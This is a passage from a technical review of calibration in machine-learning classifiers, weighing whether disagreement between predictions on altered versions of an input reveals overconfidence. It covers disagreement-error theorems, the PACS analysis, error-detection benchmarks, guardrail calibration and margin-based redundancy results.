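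The bound also fails if a change alters the correct label. If this happens for a fraction $\delta$ of the predictions in a dataset, in the worst case the classifier gets all of those right as well. Accuracy can then be as high as the mean top share plus $\delta$, so the guaranteed overconfidence falls by $\delta$. The bound of 0.05 in the earlier example becomes 0.04 if 1% of the labels change, and disappears if 5% do. Kalita and Singh's check of their altered pictures was too small to rule out a rate above 5% for a single type of change on one dataset. A bound of a few percentage points needs a much larger check of the versions to be convincing.

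When a change alters the correct label, a classifier that keeps the same prediction must be wrong on at least one version of the input. Berman and colleagues trained a network that ignores the height of points in three-dimensional space, using artificial data where height often determines the class. When height determined the class for most of the data, the network's accuracy was below about 70% and its ECE reached about 25%. The network gave the same prediction at every height, as designed, so disagreement between heights could not have revealed the problem.

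Replacing an image's content with that of another image requires labels, and with labels it is simpler to measure accuracy directly. The bound is mainly useful for changes that need no labels, such as new styles, small pixel changes or noise.

### From versions to original inputs

The bound applies to all predictions together, including those on altered versions, but users usually care about the original inputs. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on every prediction and is right on 95% of the originals. The tester makes one altered version of each original, and the predicted class changes in 30% of cases. The mean top share is then 0.85, so the classifier is overconfident by at least 0.10 overall. It is perfectly calibrated on the originals, so all the overconfidence is on the altered versions, where its accuracy is at most 75%.

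Altered images may be harder to classify simply because they look unlike anything in the real data. Wang and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 4 turned upside down, a shape that does not occur in the data. A classifier's mistakes on upside-down 4s indicate little about its reliability on upright ones.

To apply the bound to the originals, the tester has to assume a limit on how much easier they are to classify than the average input. If accuracy on the originals is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the average over all predictions, then it is at most the mean top share plus $\varepsilon$. With a mean top share of 0.92 and a mean confidence of 0.97 on the originals, the classifier is overconfident on them as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05. Small changes make a small $\varepsilon$ more plausible, but they also cause less disagreement, which weakens the bound.

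Dong and colleagues' condition for carrying calibration from one domain to another also applies here if we treat the versions and the originals as the two domains. The condition depends on the true probability that a prediction is right. They estimate this probability by adding a second output to the network and training it on labelled source data to predict whether the first output is right. We can't check whether the second output is reliable on an unseen domain, because we have no labels there.

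### Disagreement between separately trained networks

Jiang and colleagues found a stronger result, which equates disagreement with error instead of only bounding the error. They trained pairs of networks of the same design and measured how often the two assigned different classes to unlabelled test images. The disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate, but it was close to the error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal had observed this in 2020 for networks trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues found it also holds approximately for networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, or with the images in a different order.

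The table gives their averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The last column is the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) of the networks as a group. CACE takes the share of networks that choose a class as its probability and compares this with how often the class is correct. It covers all classes, not only the predicted one.

| Difference between the networks | Test error | Disagreement | Gap | CACE |
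|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting point | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| Data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| Starting point only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.030 | 0.098 |
| Order of images only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.033 | 0.101 |

Their theorem explains the match by calibration. Imagine a large collection of trained networks, and consider all images for which a share $q$ of them predicts class 0 and the rest predict class 1. Two networks drawn at random disagree on such an image with probability

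$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Now assume that the shares are calibrated, so that a fraction $q$ of these images belong to class 0. On those images, a share $1-q$ of the networks is wrong, and on the rest, a share $q$ is wrong. The average error is therefore also $2q(1-q)$. At $q = 0.8$, disagreement and error are both 0.32. The two rates are equal because calibration gives the true label the same distribution as the vote of one more network drawn from the collection.

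The argument extends to any number of classes. When calibration is imperfect, expected disagreement and expected error differ by at most the CACE. This bound is loose, since the CACE in the table is about three to four times the actual gap, but larger calibration errors go with larger gaps.

Jiang and colleagues also tested pairs of networks on PACS. When the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of training and test domain. The exceptions were networks trained on photos and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photos. The theorem applies to a new domain only if calibration holds there, and one would expect calibration to fail when networks trained on photos are tested on sketches.

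### The objection from Kirsch and Gal

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. A tester can't know that disagreement equals error on a new dataset without checking that the collection of networks is calibrated there. That check requires labels, and with labels the tester could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and suggest that calibration may be safe to assume only on data like the training data.

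Kirsch and Gal then examined whether calibration stays constant as disagreement rises. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. As they included images with more disagreement, ECE and two calibration errors that cover all classes rose on both datasets. All three were higher on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern on ImageNet and PACS. The theorem's condition therefore becomes less reliable as disagreement grows, which is when an error estimate matters most.

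This weakens the theorem but also supports the idea that disagreement accompanies miscalibration. The evidence applies only indirectly to disagreement across versions of an input, because Kirsch and Gal compared different networks on the same image. Their calibration errors also do not show whether confidence was too high or too low. They found that error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the empirical relationship may hold more widely than the theorem can explain.

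A low ECE would not be enough to satisfy the theorem's condition. Suppose 60% of the networks choose class A and 40% choose class B on every image in a group, while 60% of the images belong to A and 40% to C. The confidence in the most common prediction is 0.6 and that prediction is right 60% of the time, so the ECE is zero. Two random networks disagree with probability 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. A random network is right only when it chooses A and the image belongs to A, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the average error is 0.64, higher than the disagreement rate.

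### When agreement share is a valid confidence

The theorem also applies to versions of one input if random versions replace random networks. Suppose all versions of an image have the same true label, and let $q_k$ be the share of versions that the network assigns to class $k$. If these shares are calibrated, the expected disagreement between two random versions equals the expected error over the versions. For the predictions dog, dog, dog, cat and wolf, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the expected disagreement is 1 − 0.6² − 0.2² − 0.2² = 0.56. The average error over many images with these shares would therefore be 56%. Without the calibration assumption, the error is only guaranteed to be at least 40%, because at most three of the five predictions can be correct.

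It is tempting to go further and use the agreement share as the confidence of the original prediction, so that a prediction kept by 80% of versions has a confidence of 0.8. This is valid only if such predictions are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other share:

$$P(\text{original prediction correct} \mid A = a) = a$$

This condition does not require the altered versions to keep their label, because only the original prediction has to be correct. But at full agreement, it requires every prediction to be right, so a single mistake that stays the same across versions violates it. If a filter changes the class of many images that the classifier originally labelled correctly, their agreement share instead understates their accuracy.

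Jang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration Using Logits Transformations*, give a formula that makes the missing information explicit. For any group of predictions with average agreement share $\gamma$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha\gamma + \beta(1-\gamma)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accuracy of the original predictions when a random version keeps the class, and $\beta$ is their accuracy when it changes the class. The formula splits accuracy into two parts, so the group's average confidence is right only if it equals their sum. Measuring $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires labels, but measuring the share $\gamma$ does not. In four ImageNet networks, with noise added to the logits instead of changes made to the images, $\alpha$ was between 0.82 and 0.86 and $\beta$ between 0.50 and 0.53. Predictions that changed under noise were still right about half the time, and those that did not change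 were wrong about one time in six. These figures pool all images, so they do not show whether predictions with a particular $\gamma$ are right at that rate, for example whether those with $\gamma = 0.8$ are right 80% of the time.

The choice of versions also matters. In *Consistency Calibration*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024) call a classifier perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches the agreement share over "suitable" versions. On CIFAR-10, they found that overly strong image changes made the share a worse confidence estimate than milder ones. A tester can use labelled source images to choose the strength of the changes, or to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. On an unseen domain, the chosen strength and the estimates may be wrong, as may a temperature fitted on source data, because the relationship between the score and accuracy can change.

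## Correlations between inconsistency and overconfidence on unseen domains

Inconsistent predictions may tend to occur with overconfidence even where they can't prove it. Choi and colleagues looked for this correlation on PACS and concluded that overconfidence from inconsistent predictions is the main obstacle to calibration on unseen domains. Their analysis doesn't rule out several other explanations. Studies of error detection support the narrower claim that inconsistency helps identify wrong predictions.

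### The PACS analysis

For each image in the held-out domain, Choi and colleagues had four predictions under different styles and five under increasing content noise. They sorted the images by logit variance, separately for style and content, and computed the ECE of images with the same variance.

ECE rose with variance under both style and content changes. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so reliability diagrams were also drawn for the 5% of images with the highest variance and the 5% with the lowest. For both kinds of change, predictions were more overconfident on the high-variance images.

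These diagrams cover only the extremes, so they can't show how much of the network's overconfidence comes from inconsistent images. On held-out sketches, the uncalibrated network had an ECE of 14.6%. If all of this were overconfidence, and confidence exceeded accuracy by 50 points on the most variable 5% of sketches, those sketches would account for 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points of the ECE, and the other 95% for the remaining 12.1. To call inconsistency the main obstacle, we would need the signed gap between confidence and accuracy over the whole range of variances, including images whose predictions hardly change.

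The rise in ECE may also be partly a statistical artefact. Five per cent of a PACS domain is only about 80 to 200 images, and in small groups chance alone pushes ECE above zero. The effect is stronger when accuracy is closer to 50%. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 80 predictions spread evenly over the four confidence bins between 0.5 and 0.9, their ECE will be about 0.08 on average. For 80 calibrated predictions at a confidence of 0.99, it will be about 0.01. If inconsistent images have lower confidence and accuracy, small groups of them will have a higher ECE even without any miscalibration. This can't explain why the reliability diagrams show overconfidence in particular, since chance errors go in both directions.

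### Other explanations for the correlation

Choi and colleagues only sorted images by a measured property, although they present the reliability diagrams as a "causality analysis". To test whether inconsistency causes overconfidence, they would have had to change a network's consistency while keeping its accuracy the same, and see whether its overconfidence changed. Berman and colleagues came closer to such a test with their galaxy classifiers, whose ECE did not steadily fall as they became consistent under more rotations.

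Low accuracy alone could produce the correlation between inconsistency and overconfidence. Suppose a network gives every sketch a confidence of 0.95. The overconfidence of any group of sketches is then 0.95 minus the group's accuracy, so any measure that predicts mistakes also predicts overconfidence. Even the number of pen strokes would predict it if sketches with fewer strokes were harder to recognise. A hard image can cause both unstable and wrong predictions, and making the predictions more stable would not make the image easier to recognise.

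The scale of the logits could also explain the correlation, because logit variance grows with it. Suppose a network is equally likely to be right about two images, but gives logits of (2, 1, 0) for one and (4, 2, 0) for the other. Its confidence is 0.67 on the first and 0.87 on the second, so it is more overconfident (or less underconfident) on the second. Larger logits would raise both the variance and the overconfidence, even if the predicted class never changed.

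Logit variance under style changes may also partly measure an image's distance from the training data. The new styles all come from the source domains, so an image changes more if its own statistics are far from theirs. Its variance may then be high just because its style is unusual, and a network is also more likely to misclassify unusual images.

Another problem is that the strongest content noise may leave too little of the object to recognise. Choi and colleagues write that they drew the reliability diagrams "after applying style/content shifts", which could mean that the diagrams include predictions on noisy versions or only predictions on the originals. If they include noisy versions, some of the apparent overconfidence comes from the noise and not from the original images. Otherwise, the noise makes the variance a cruder measure but doesn't add mistakes to the diagrams.

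A control for these explanations would compare images with the same logit scale, difficulty or distance from the source domains. Choi and colleagues list supplementary experiments on a larger dataset, the weights in their loss, the choice of layer, and calibration during training, but none of these would separate inconsistency from the alternatives. The analysis itself uses one dataset with seven classes.

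### What the comparison at equal confidence establishes

The reliability diagrams are stronger evidence than the rise in ECE because they compare images at similar confidence. If the network classifies inconsistent images correctly less often than consistent ones at a confidence of 0.9, the difference can't be due to higher confidence on the inconsistent ones. Consistency therefore provides some information about accuracy that confidence doesn't.

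Such information would be useful whatever its cause. Even if the inconsistent images are simply harder, a method could use it to lower confidence on inconsistent predictions without making the consistent ones underconfident. The cause matters more for a method that tries to reduce overconfidence by making predictions more consistent.

Matching on confidence does not fully remove the effect of logit scale, because the softmax compresses large differences. With two classes, logit margins of 5 and 10 give confidences of 0.993 and 0.99995, which land in the same bin. Many overconfident predictions fall in this range, so a stricter comparison would hold the margin fixed.

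### Early studies of altered images

The idea that unstable predictions are often wrong is older than the PACS analysis. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, altered photographs in five ways: a horizontal flip, a slight horizontal blur, conversion to greyscale, higher contrast, and gamma correction, which changes brightness. They first scored each image by the KL divergence between the prediction for the original and the prediction for one altered copy. On STL-10, with a classifier that was about 70% accurate, this score detected mistakes at best about as well as confidence did, with an AUROC ranging from 0.708 for greyscale to 0.809 for the flip, compared with 0.807 for confidence.

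They then tested whether the two kinds of information work better together. They trained a small network, the detector, to predict from the classifier's logits whether its answer was wrong. On STL-10, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.813 with the logits of the original image alone. Adding the logits of all five altered copies raised this to 0.846. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in a hundred classes, the altered copies raised the AUROC from 0.848 to 0.864, compared with 0.834 for confidence. On ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 0.866 to 0.875.

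Comparing the two detectors separates the effect of the altered copies from the effect of training a detector on all the logits. The copies account for most of the improvement over confidence on STL-10 but only about half of it on CIFAR-100. The detector is also trained on labelled images from the test domain, which would not be available for an unseen domain.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested their method on unfamiliar data by giving the STL-10 classifiers a mixture of STL-10 images and photographs of house numbers. Every answer for a house number is wrong because the classifiers have no digit classes. For the ordinary classifier, a detector trained only on familiar images had an AUROC of 0.825, barely better than the 0.818 for confidence. The gains were larger, 0.049 and 0.157, for two specially trained classifiers. When the detector's training also included a different set of unfamiliar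 images, its AUROC rose to 0.898 with the ordinary classifier. What the detector learns from familiar images may therefore transfer poorly. The test is an imperfect guide to PACS, where the classes stay the same and many predictions on the unseen domain are right.

In a revision of this work, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, dropped the detector and averaged the probability of the original class over all the altered copies:

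$$r = \frac{1}{V+1}\sum_{v=0}^{V} p^{(v)}_{\hat y}$$

They judged this score by how well it orders predictions, from 0 (the worst possible order) to 100 (the best). The table compares it with ordinary confidence.

| Dataset and classifier | Confidence | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-8 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| STL-10, Wide-ResNet | 91.7 | 93.0 |
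| SVHN (house numbers), VGG-8 | 69.0 | 83.9 |

The gain is about one point on the four photographic datasets and nearly 15 points on house numbers. A user who accepts an error rate of 1% could keep 56% of the house-number predictions instead of 17%. On ImageNet, the same limit would let the user keep only 1.7 percentage points more. The average includes the model's confidence on the original image, so the gain shows that altered copies help but not how well disagreement works alone.

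Bahat and Shakhnarovich used a small labelled part of each dataset to choose the alterations. When they ranked predictions by the confidence on a single altered copy, a horizontal flip reduced the quality of the ranking from 68 to 39 on house numbers but slightly improved it for the STL-10 classifier in the table. The benefit of flipping also depended on training. Averaging the original with its flipped copy gained 1.4 points for an STL-10 classifier that had not seen flipped images in training, but only 0.25 for one that had. An alteration thus seems to reveal less about a classifier's mistakes if the classifier has learned to ignore it.

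### Finding mistakes made with high confidence

Wei and colleagues designed A³Rank to find mistakes whose confidence is high enough to pass a check. It orders unlabelled images so that a person can check the most suspicious ones first. The score starts from the confidence of the original prediction, and each altered copy can then raise or lower it. Let $\hat y$ be the original class and $m$ the most common class among the copies. The score is

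$$\hat p \;+\!\! \sum_{v:\,\hat y^{(v)}=\hat y}\!\!\left(p^{(v)}_{\hat y}-p^{(v)}_{m}\right) \;+\!\! \sum_{v:\,\hat y^{(v)}=m}\!\!\left(p^{(v)}_{\hat y}-p^{(v)}_{m}+p_m-p_{\hat y}\right) \;-\!\! \sum_{v:\,\hat y^{(v)}\neq \hat y,\,m}\!\!\left(\hat p^{(v)}-p^{(v)}_{\hat y}\right)$$

and the lowest scores come first. In the paper's example, a classifier labels a picture "bird" with a confidence of 0.95. Of four altered copies, one is still a bird to the classifier, two are cats and one gets a third class. The bird copy adds 0.60, the cats subtract 1.28 and 1.37, and the last copy subtracts 0.09. The final score of −1.19 puts the picture near the top of the list despite its high confidence.

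If the classifier assigns every copy the original class, then $m = \hat y$, every added term is zero and the score equals the confidence. A wrong prediction that stays the same across the copies and has a confidence of 0.99 therefore ends up near the bottom of the list.

Wei and colleagues tested the method with a small convolutional network, ResNet20, on three datasets of tiny images. They made the test images by adding snow, frost, fog or brightness to training images, so the network had been trained on the clean versions but not the altered ones. They compared the method with Dropout, which repeats the prediction with parts of the network randomly switched off, Dissector, which follows how the prediction develops from layer to layer, and DeepGini, which uses only the spread of the original probabilities. Each method ranked all the images, and they counted the wrong predictions with a confidence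 above 0.9 in the first tenth of each ranking.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropout | 82 | 4 | 19 |
| Dissector | 119 | 8 | 4 |
| A³Rank | 270 | 37 | 172 |

The zeros for DeepGini are weak evidence of whether disagreement adds information beyond confidence. DeepGini ranks the least confident predictions first, so confident mistakes can't reach the first tenth as long as there are enough uncertain predictions to fill it. A fairer test would rank only predictions with confidence above 0.9, once by confidence and once by disagreement.

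A³Rank has a smaller advantage over DeepGini when all mistakes are counted, not just confident ones. In the first tenth of CIFAR-10 images, about 68% were mistakes with A³Rank's ordering, compared with 60% with DeepGini's. The figures were 84% and 81% on CIFAR-100, and 68% and 62% on CINIC-10. These percentages are calculated from the improvement over random order that Wei and colleagues report. Disagreement between copies thus helped on all three datasets, but much less than the counts of confident mistakes suggest.

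Many confident mistakes also remain unfound. In CIFAR-10, 5.8% of the predictions with confidence above 0.9 were wrong. If three quarters of the 50,000 images had predictions that confident, about 2,200 were confident mistakes, and the 270 found in the first tenth were roughly one in eight of them.

None of this shows that the network was overconfident, since Wei and colleagues report neither the ECE nor the average confidence of the predictions above the 0.9 threshold. An accuracy of 94.2% on those predictions would mean overconfidence if their average confidence was 0.98, but underconfidence if it was 0.92.

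The researchers also used the mistakes they found to train a second filter for confident predictions. On CIFAR-10, it rejected between 64% and 93% of new confident mistakes, depending on the threshold and the number of images checked. In some CIFAR-100 tests, it rejected 99.9%. These rates cover only mistakes, so a filter that rejected every prediction would score 100%. The researchers rely on the filter's inventors, who reported that it rejects a low share of correct predictions. Without that share for the researchers' own data, we can't tell from the rejection rates how well the filter separates correct predictions from mistakes.

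### Text and safety classifiers

Versions of a text can also be made by rewording or reformatting the same content. In the language-model study described earlier, answers that changed with the wording of a question had much higher odds of being wrong. As in the image studies, this result links inconsistency to error, but it does not measure confidence. Of the studies discussed in this section, only the PACS analysis reports calibration by degree of inconsistency across versions, and it used a convolutional network, not a vision transformer, a vision-language model or a text classifier.

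The closest evidence for text comes from *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), a study of guardrails, which are classifiers that label a user's request or an AI system's output as safe or unsafe. The same harmful request can reach a guardrail as a single message, as part of a conversation, or in the log of an AI agent that uses software tools. The study's starting model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an ECE between 2% and 9% on eight tests with ordinary requests and responses, but between 40% and 49% on three tests with unfamiliar formats or safety rules. The tests also differ in content, so the format may not account for the whole increase.

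To improve the model, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and wrote each in up to five formats. They added two terms to the usual training loss. An alignment term pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case. A calibration term compares the model's confidence in one format with the average probability it gives the correct label in the other formats, and penalises confidence above this average more than confidence below it. They trained the model with and without each term and obtained the following ECE values, in per cent, on the three unfamiliar tests.

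| Added to the usual loss | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.59 | 37.84 | 22.08 |
| Alignment | 26.44 | 38.05 | 25.36 |
| Calibration | 10.58 | 8.91 | 5.74 |
| Both | 7.93 | 9.95 | 5.94 |

The alignment term comes closest here to an experiment on consistency, because it pushes the model to represent all formats of a case similarly. Without the calibration term, it raised the F1 score by 9 to 19 points. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases found with the share of alarms that are right. Yet ECE fell on only one of the three tests and rose by 3 points on another. Aligning the representations did not reliably improve calibration, which is evidence against the idea that inconsistency is the main cause of miscalibration.

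The calibration term reduced ECE on every test, by 16 to 29 points, but it does not measure disagreement. If the model labels a harmful request "safe" with a confidence of 0.95 in every format, its predictions agree perfectly. The correct label still gets a probability of only 0.05, so the term penalises a gap of 0.90. The model therefore learns from labelled mistakes, including those it makes consistently. One could test whether the other formats matter by computing the target from the correct label's probability in a single format and comparing the results.

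The three unfamiliar tests come from separate benchmarks, not from the same cases rewritten in several formats, so they can't show whether the model is more overconfident on cases where its answer depends on the format. A direct test would give a guardrail each labelled case in all the formats, group the cases by how much its answers disagree across formats, and compare the groups' signed gaps at the same confidence.

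## Controlled comparisons with softmax confidence

Each altered version of an input requires another run of the classifier, whereas confidence comes with the original prediction. Disagreement is therefore useful only if it gives a tester information about accuracy that the original output doesn't. Confidence is hard to beat at detecting wrong predictions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared detection methods on ordinary images, corrupted images and images from new subclasses or classes, and none beat confidence across the whole range. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports the same for medical images. One score it tested was the best at one clinical site but fell short at another.

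Kalita and Singh made this comparison for altered versions of an image. They found that disagreement on ordinary images mostly repeats what the margin already shows. Disagreement added information under some kinds of corruption, but they could rarely use it without labelled examples of similar corruption.

### How far the logits must move

Their explanation starts from an inequality about when a change to an image can alter the predicted class. Let $\gamma$ be the margin of the original prediction, and let the displacement $\Delta = z^{(v)} - z$ be the change in the logits from the original to version $v$. If the predicted class changes, then

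$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|, \qquad \|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k^2}$$

For another class to overtake the top class, the decrease in the top class's logit plus the increase in the other class's logit must be at least the margin $\gamma$. For a displacement of a given length, this sum is largest when the top logit falls by as much as the other rises and no other logit changes. The sum is then $\sqrt{2}$ times the length.

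The logits (3, 1, 0) have a margin of 2. A displacement of (−0.8, 0.9, 0) has length 1.20, and $\sqrt{2}$ times that is 1.70. This is less than the margin, so the predicted class can't change, and the first class still leads in the new logits, (2.2, 1.9, 0). A displacement of (−1.2, 1.1, 0) has length 1.63, and $\sqrt{2}$ times that is 2.30. This is more than the margin, so the class can change, and the second class leads in the new logits, (1.8, 2.1, 0).

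The inequality can rule out a change of class but can't guarantee one. For example, a displacement of (2, 2, 2) is much longer than either of these, but it raises every logit equally, so the prediction doesn't change. The sketch in the opening example had a margin of 4, so the new texture statistics must have moved its logits by at least 2.8.

### When disagreement adds information

A change of class thus depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on the displacement, which it doesn't. Any new information has to come from the displacement. Kalita and Singh turn this into a condition for redundancy. If right and wrong predictions with the same original logits move in the same way under the changes, the agreement share $A$ and the mean change in confidence $D$ add nothing to the logits:

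$$P(\text{correct} \mid z, A, D) = P(\text{correct} \mid z)$$

Suppose 100 images have logits of (3, 1, 0), and the classifier is right on 80 of them. If blurring changes a quarter of the right predictions and a quarter of the wrong ones, 20 right and 5 wrong predictions change. The original accuracy is then 80% both among the predictions that change and among those that don't, so whether a prediction changes doesn't help identify the errors. If blurring instead changes 10% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, the original accuracy is 44% among those that change and 88% among the rest.

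Disagreement between predictions can correlate with error across a whole dataset even when it adds no information beyond softmax confidence. Predictions with small margins are wrong more often and also change more easily, so comparing all stable predictions with all unstable ones will show a difference in accuracy that the margin alone could explain.

The condition refers to the best possible use of all the original logits. Confidence is only one number computed from them, so a consistency score could beat it merely because the score reflects information in those logits that confidence leaves out. A strict test has to compare a score based on all the original logits with one that also uses the altered versions of the input.

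### The 2026 comparison

Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations, each with 1,000 test images and the six mild pixel changes described earlier. The four datasets were CIFAR-10, STL-10, Intel-Scene (scene photographs) and OCTMNIST (retinal scans). They repeated each configuration with three random seeds.

Most of the networks had frozen ImageNet weights and a newly trained last layer. These were four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on every dataset, and a wider set of 13 architectures on CIFAR-10. Another group used five last layers on the same frozen network as a small ensemble. The remaining 14 networks were public models with all layers trained on CIFAR-10. The variety matters because a frozen network with a new last layer may have unusual logits, so a result found only in such networks would be weak evidence about ordinary classifiers.

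The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions on clean images. The consistency score is the average of $A$ and $1-D$.

| Networks | Runs | Confidence | Margin | Consistency score | Agreement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
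| 13 architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Last-layer ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Softmax confidence outperformed the consistency score in every group. In the frozen convolutional networks the difference was 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.073, and it had the same sign in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. The two scores were closest in the fully trained networks, but even there the consistency score did better in only 3 of 42 runs. The consistency score also required running the classifier seven times per image, which slowed prediction by a factor of 8 to 15 on the researchers' laptop.

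The choice of formula explains little of this. Tracking the probability of the original class, which detects when the prediction switches to another class with equal confidence, gave an AUROC of 0.817 on the frozen convolutional networks, no better than before. Comparing all the class probabilities gave 0.828, and rescaling the change in confidence gave 0.833. Changing the weights of the two halves of the score also made almost no difference.

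### Comparisons at equal confidence or margin

Confident mistakes matter most for overconfidence. The test of A³Rank by Wei and colleagues left open whether, among confident predictions, disagreement finds these mistakes better than ranking by confidence does. Kalita and Singh made this kind of comparison on clean images. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, the AUROC was 0.508 for the agreement share, 0.692 for the consistency score and 0.773 for the margin. The margin still works in this range because it keeps differences that the softmax compresses.

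A change of class may still be informative despite the AUROC of 0.508. Confident predictions have large margins, so mild alterations rarely change them, and nearly all have the same agreement share. Suppose a single alteration changes the class of 1% of the right predictions and 3% of the wrong ones. A change then triples the odds of a mistake, but the AUROC is only 0.51 because almost every pair of one right and one wrong prediction is tied. Such a signal could be worth acting on when it appears, but it would miss 97% of the confident mistakes.

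Kalita and Singh tested whether the scores work better together by fitting a logistic regression, which turns several scores into one probability that a prediction is right. Adding the agreement share to confidence and margin raised the AUROC by 0.001. Adding the change in confidence as well brought it to 0.001 below the AUROC for confidence and margin alone.

They also tested the mechanism by sorting the images of each of the 84 runs with frozen convolutional networks and transformers into ten bins by margin and checking whether wrong predictions had longer displacements within a bin. The average AUROC was 0.515, hardly above chance, and the agreement share reached 0.535. Across all images, displacement length was almost unrelated to margin in the convolutional networks (rank correlation of −0.02). The changes moved right and wrong predictions by about the same amount, and the predictions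 that changed class were mostly those with small margins.

This is good evidence for redundancy on clean images, but the test has two gaps. It used only the length of the displacement, although whether the predicted class changes also depends on the direction. It also covers confident mistakes poorly. It only counted bins with at least five correct and five wrong predictions, and an average run had about 15 mistakes among 600 predictions with confidence above 0.90. Those 600 predictions fill roughly six bins, so at most three of these bins could have had enough mistakes to count.

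### Guaranteed stability from the margin

If the margin largely determines which predictions change, a tester should be able to identify stable predictions without altering the images. Kalita and Singh derive a rule for doing this from their inequality. For each image in an unlabelled calibration set, the tester computes $\sqrt{2}$ times the longest displacement under the six changes, then takes roughly the 95th percentile of these values as a threshold. The tester certifies a new image's prediction as stable if its margin exceeds the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the probability that its prediction is certified and still changes is at most 5%.

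On average, 23% of images received a certificate. The guarantee covers all images together, so more than a fifth of the certified images could change class without violating it, but almost none did. The classifiers were right on 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the others. A certificate guarantees only that the predicted class is stable, so this difference in accuracy again reflects the margin.

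The share ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. When the threshold was set on clean images, at most 0.8% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images qualified. None of these changed class, but the guarantee no longer applies to them. The rule is therefore of little use on an unseen domain unless the tester has unlabelled images from that domain to set a new threshold.

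### Averaging versions instead of comparing them

One score based on altered versions beat confidence on clean images, although Kalita and Singh had predicted that none would. It averages the classifier's confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image. In the networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for ordinary confidence. In the 13 frozen architectures, it only tied with confidence, at 0.865, while agreement between the same kinds of copies reached 0.742.

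The researchers consider this compatible with their theory because averaging can better estimate the probability that a prediction is right, while agreement is only a noisier measure of that probability. But the redundancy argument applies to averages too. If displacements carried no information beyond the original logits, an average could still beat confidence, but it couldn't beat the best score computed from those logits.

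The detector experiments of Bahat and Shakhnarovich, described earlier, come closer to the strict test. Giving the detector the logits of the altered copies as well as those of the original image raised the AUROC for all six of their STL-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, by 0.016 to 0.051. When the test images included classes that the classifier had never seen, the AUROC rose from 0.716 to 0.762 on average. Unless the detector given only the original logits used them poorly, right and wrong predictions with the same original logits must have changed differently when the images were altered.

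These results limit how far the redundancy found in 2026 generalises. Flipping an image or removing its colour changes it more than rotating it by two degrees, and the detector used the logits of every copy, including information about which classes gained. A single disagreement score loses much of that detail. In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) tested such a score, the KL divergence between the predictions for an image and its mirror image. On five classifiers, its AUROC for finding ordinary mistakes ranged from 0.017 below that of confidence to 0.010 above it. On ImageNet it reached 0.852, compared with 0.842 for confidence, but the detector that used several altered copies did better than both.

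Altered copies thus seem to add some information even for clean images, but reducing them to a measure of disagreement loses most of it. If a method averages predictions over the copies and outperforms confidence, that result is therefore weak evidence that disagreement is a useful signal.

### Corrupted images

The redundancy condition should fail when something has distorted the original output. Two images can then have the same logits, one because it clearly shows a dog and the other because its noise happens to resemble a dog's features. A change that weakens the noise would alter only the second image's logits.

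Kalita and Singh tested this with the 14 fully trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. Over all corruptions, the consistency score had a slightly lower AUROC than confidence (0.828 against 0.835). Its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's under the four kinds of noise, but about 0.04 lower under blur and similar or lower under weather effects and digital artefacts.

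Noise also produced the most overconfidence, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 38 points on average. The best single change under noise was the slight blur, whose consistency score had an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring partly removes the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Stronger changes did not generally help. On clean images, strengthening all six changes lowered the AUROC of the consistency score from 0.903 to 0.755.

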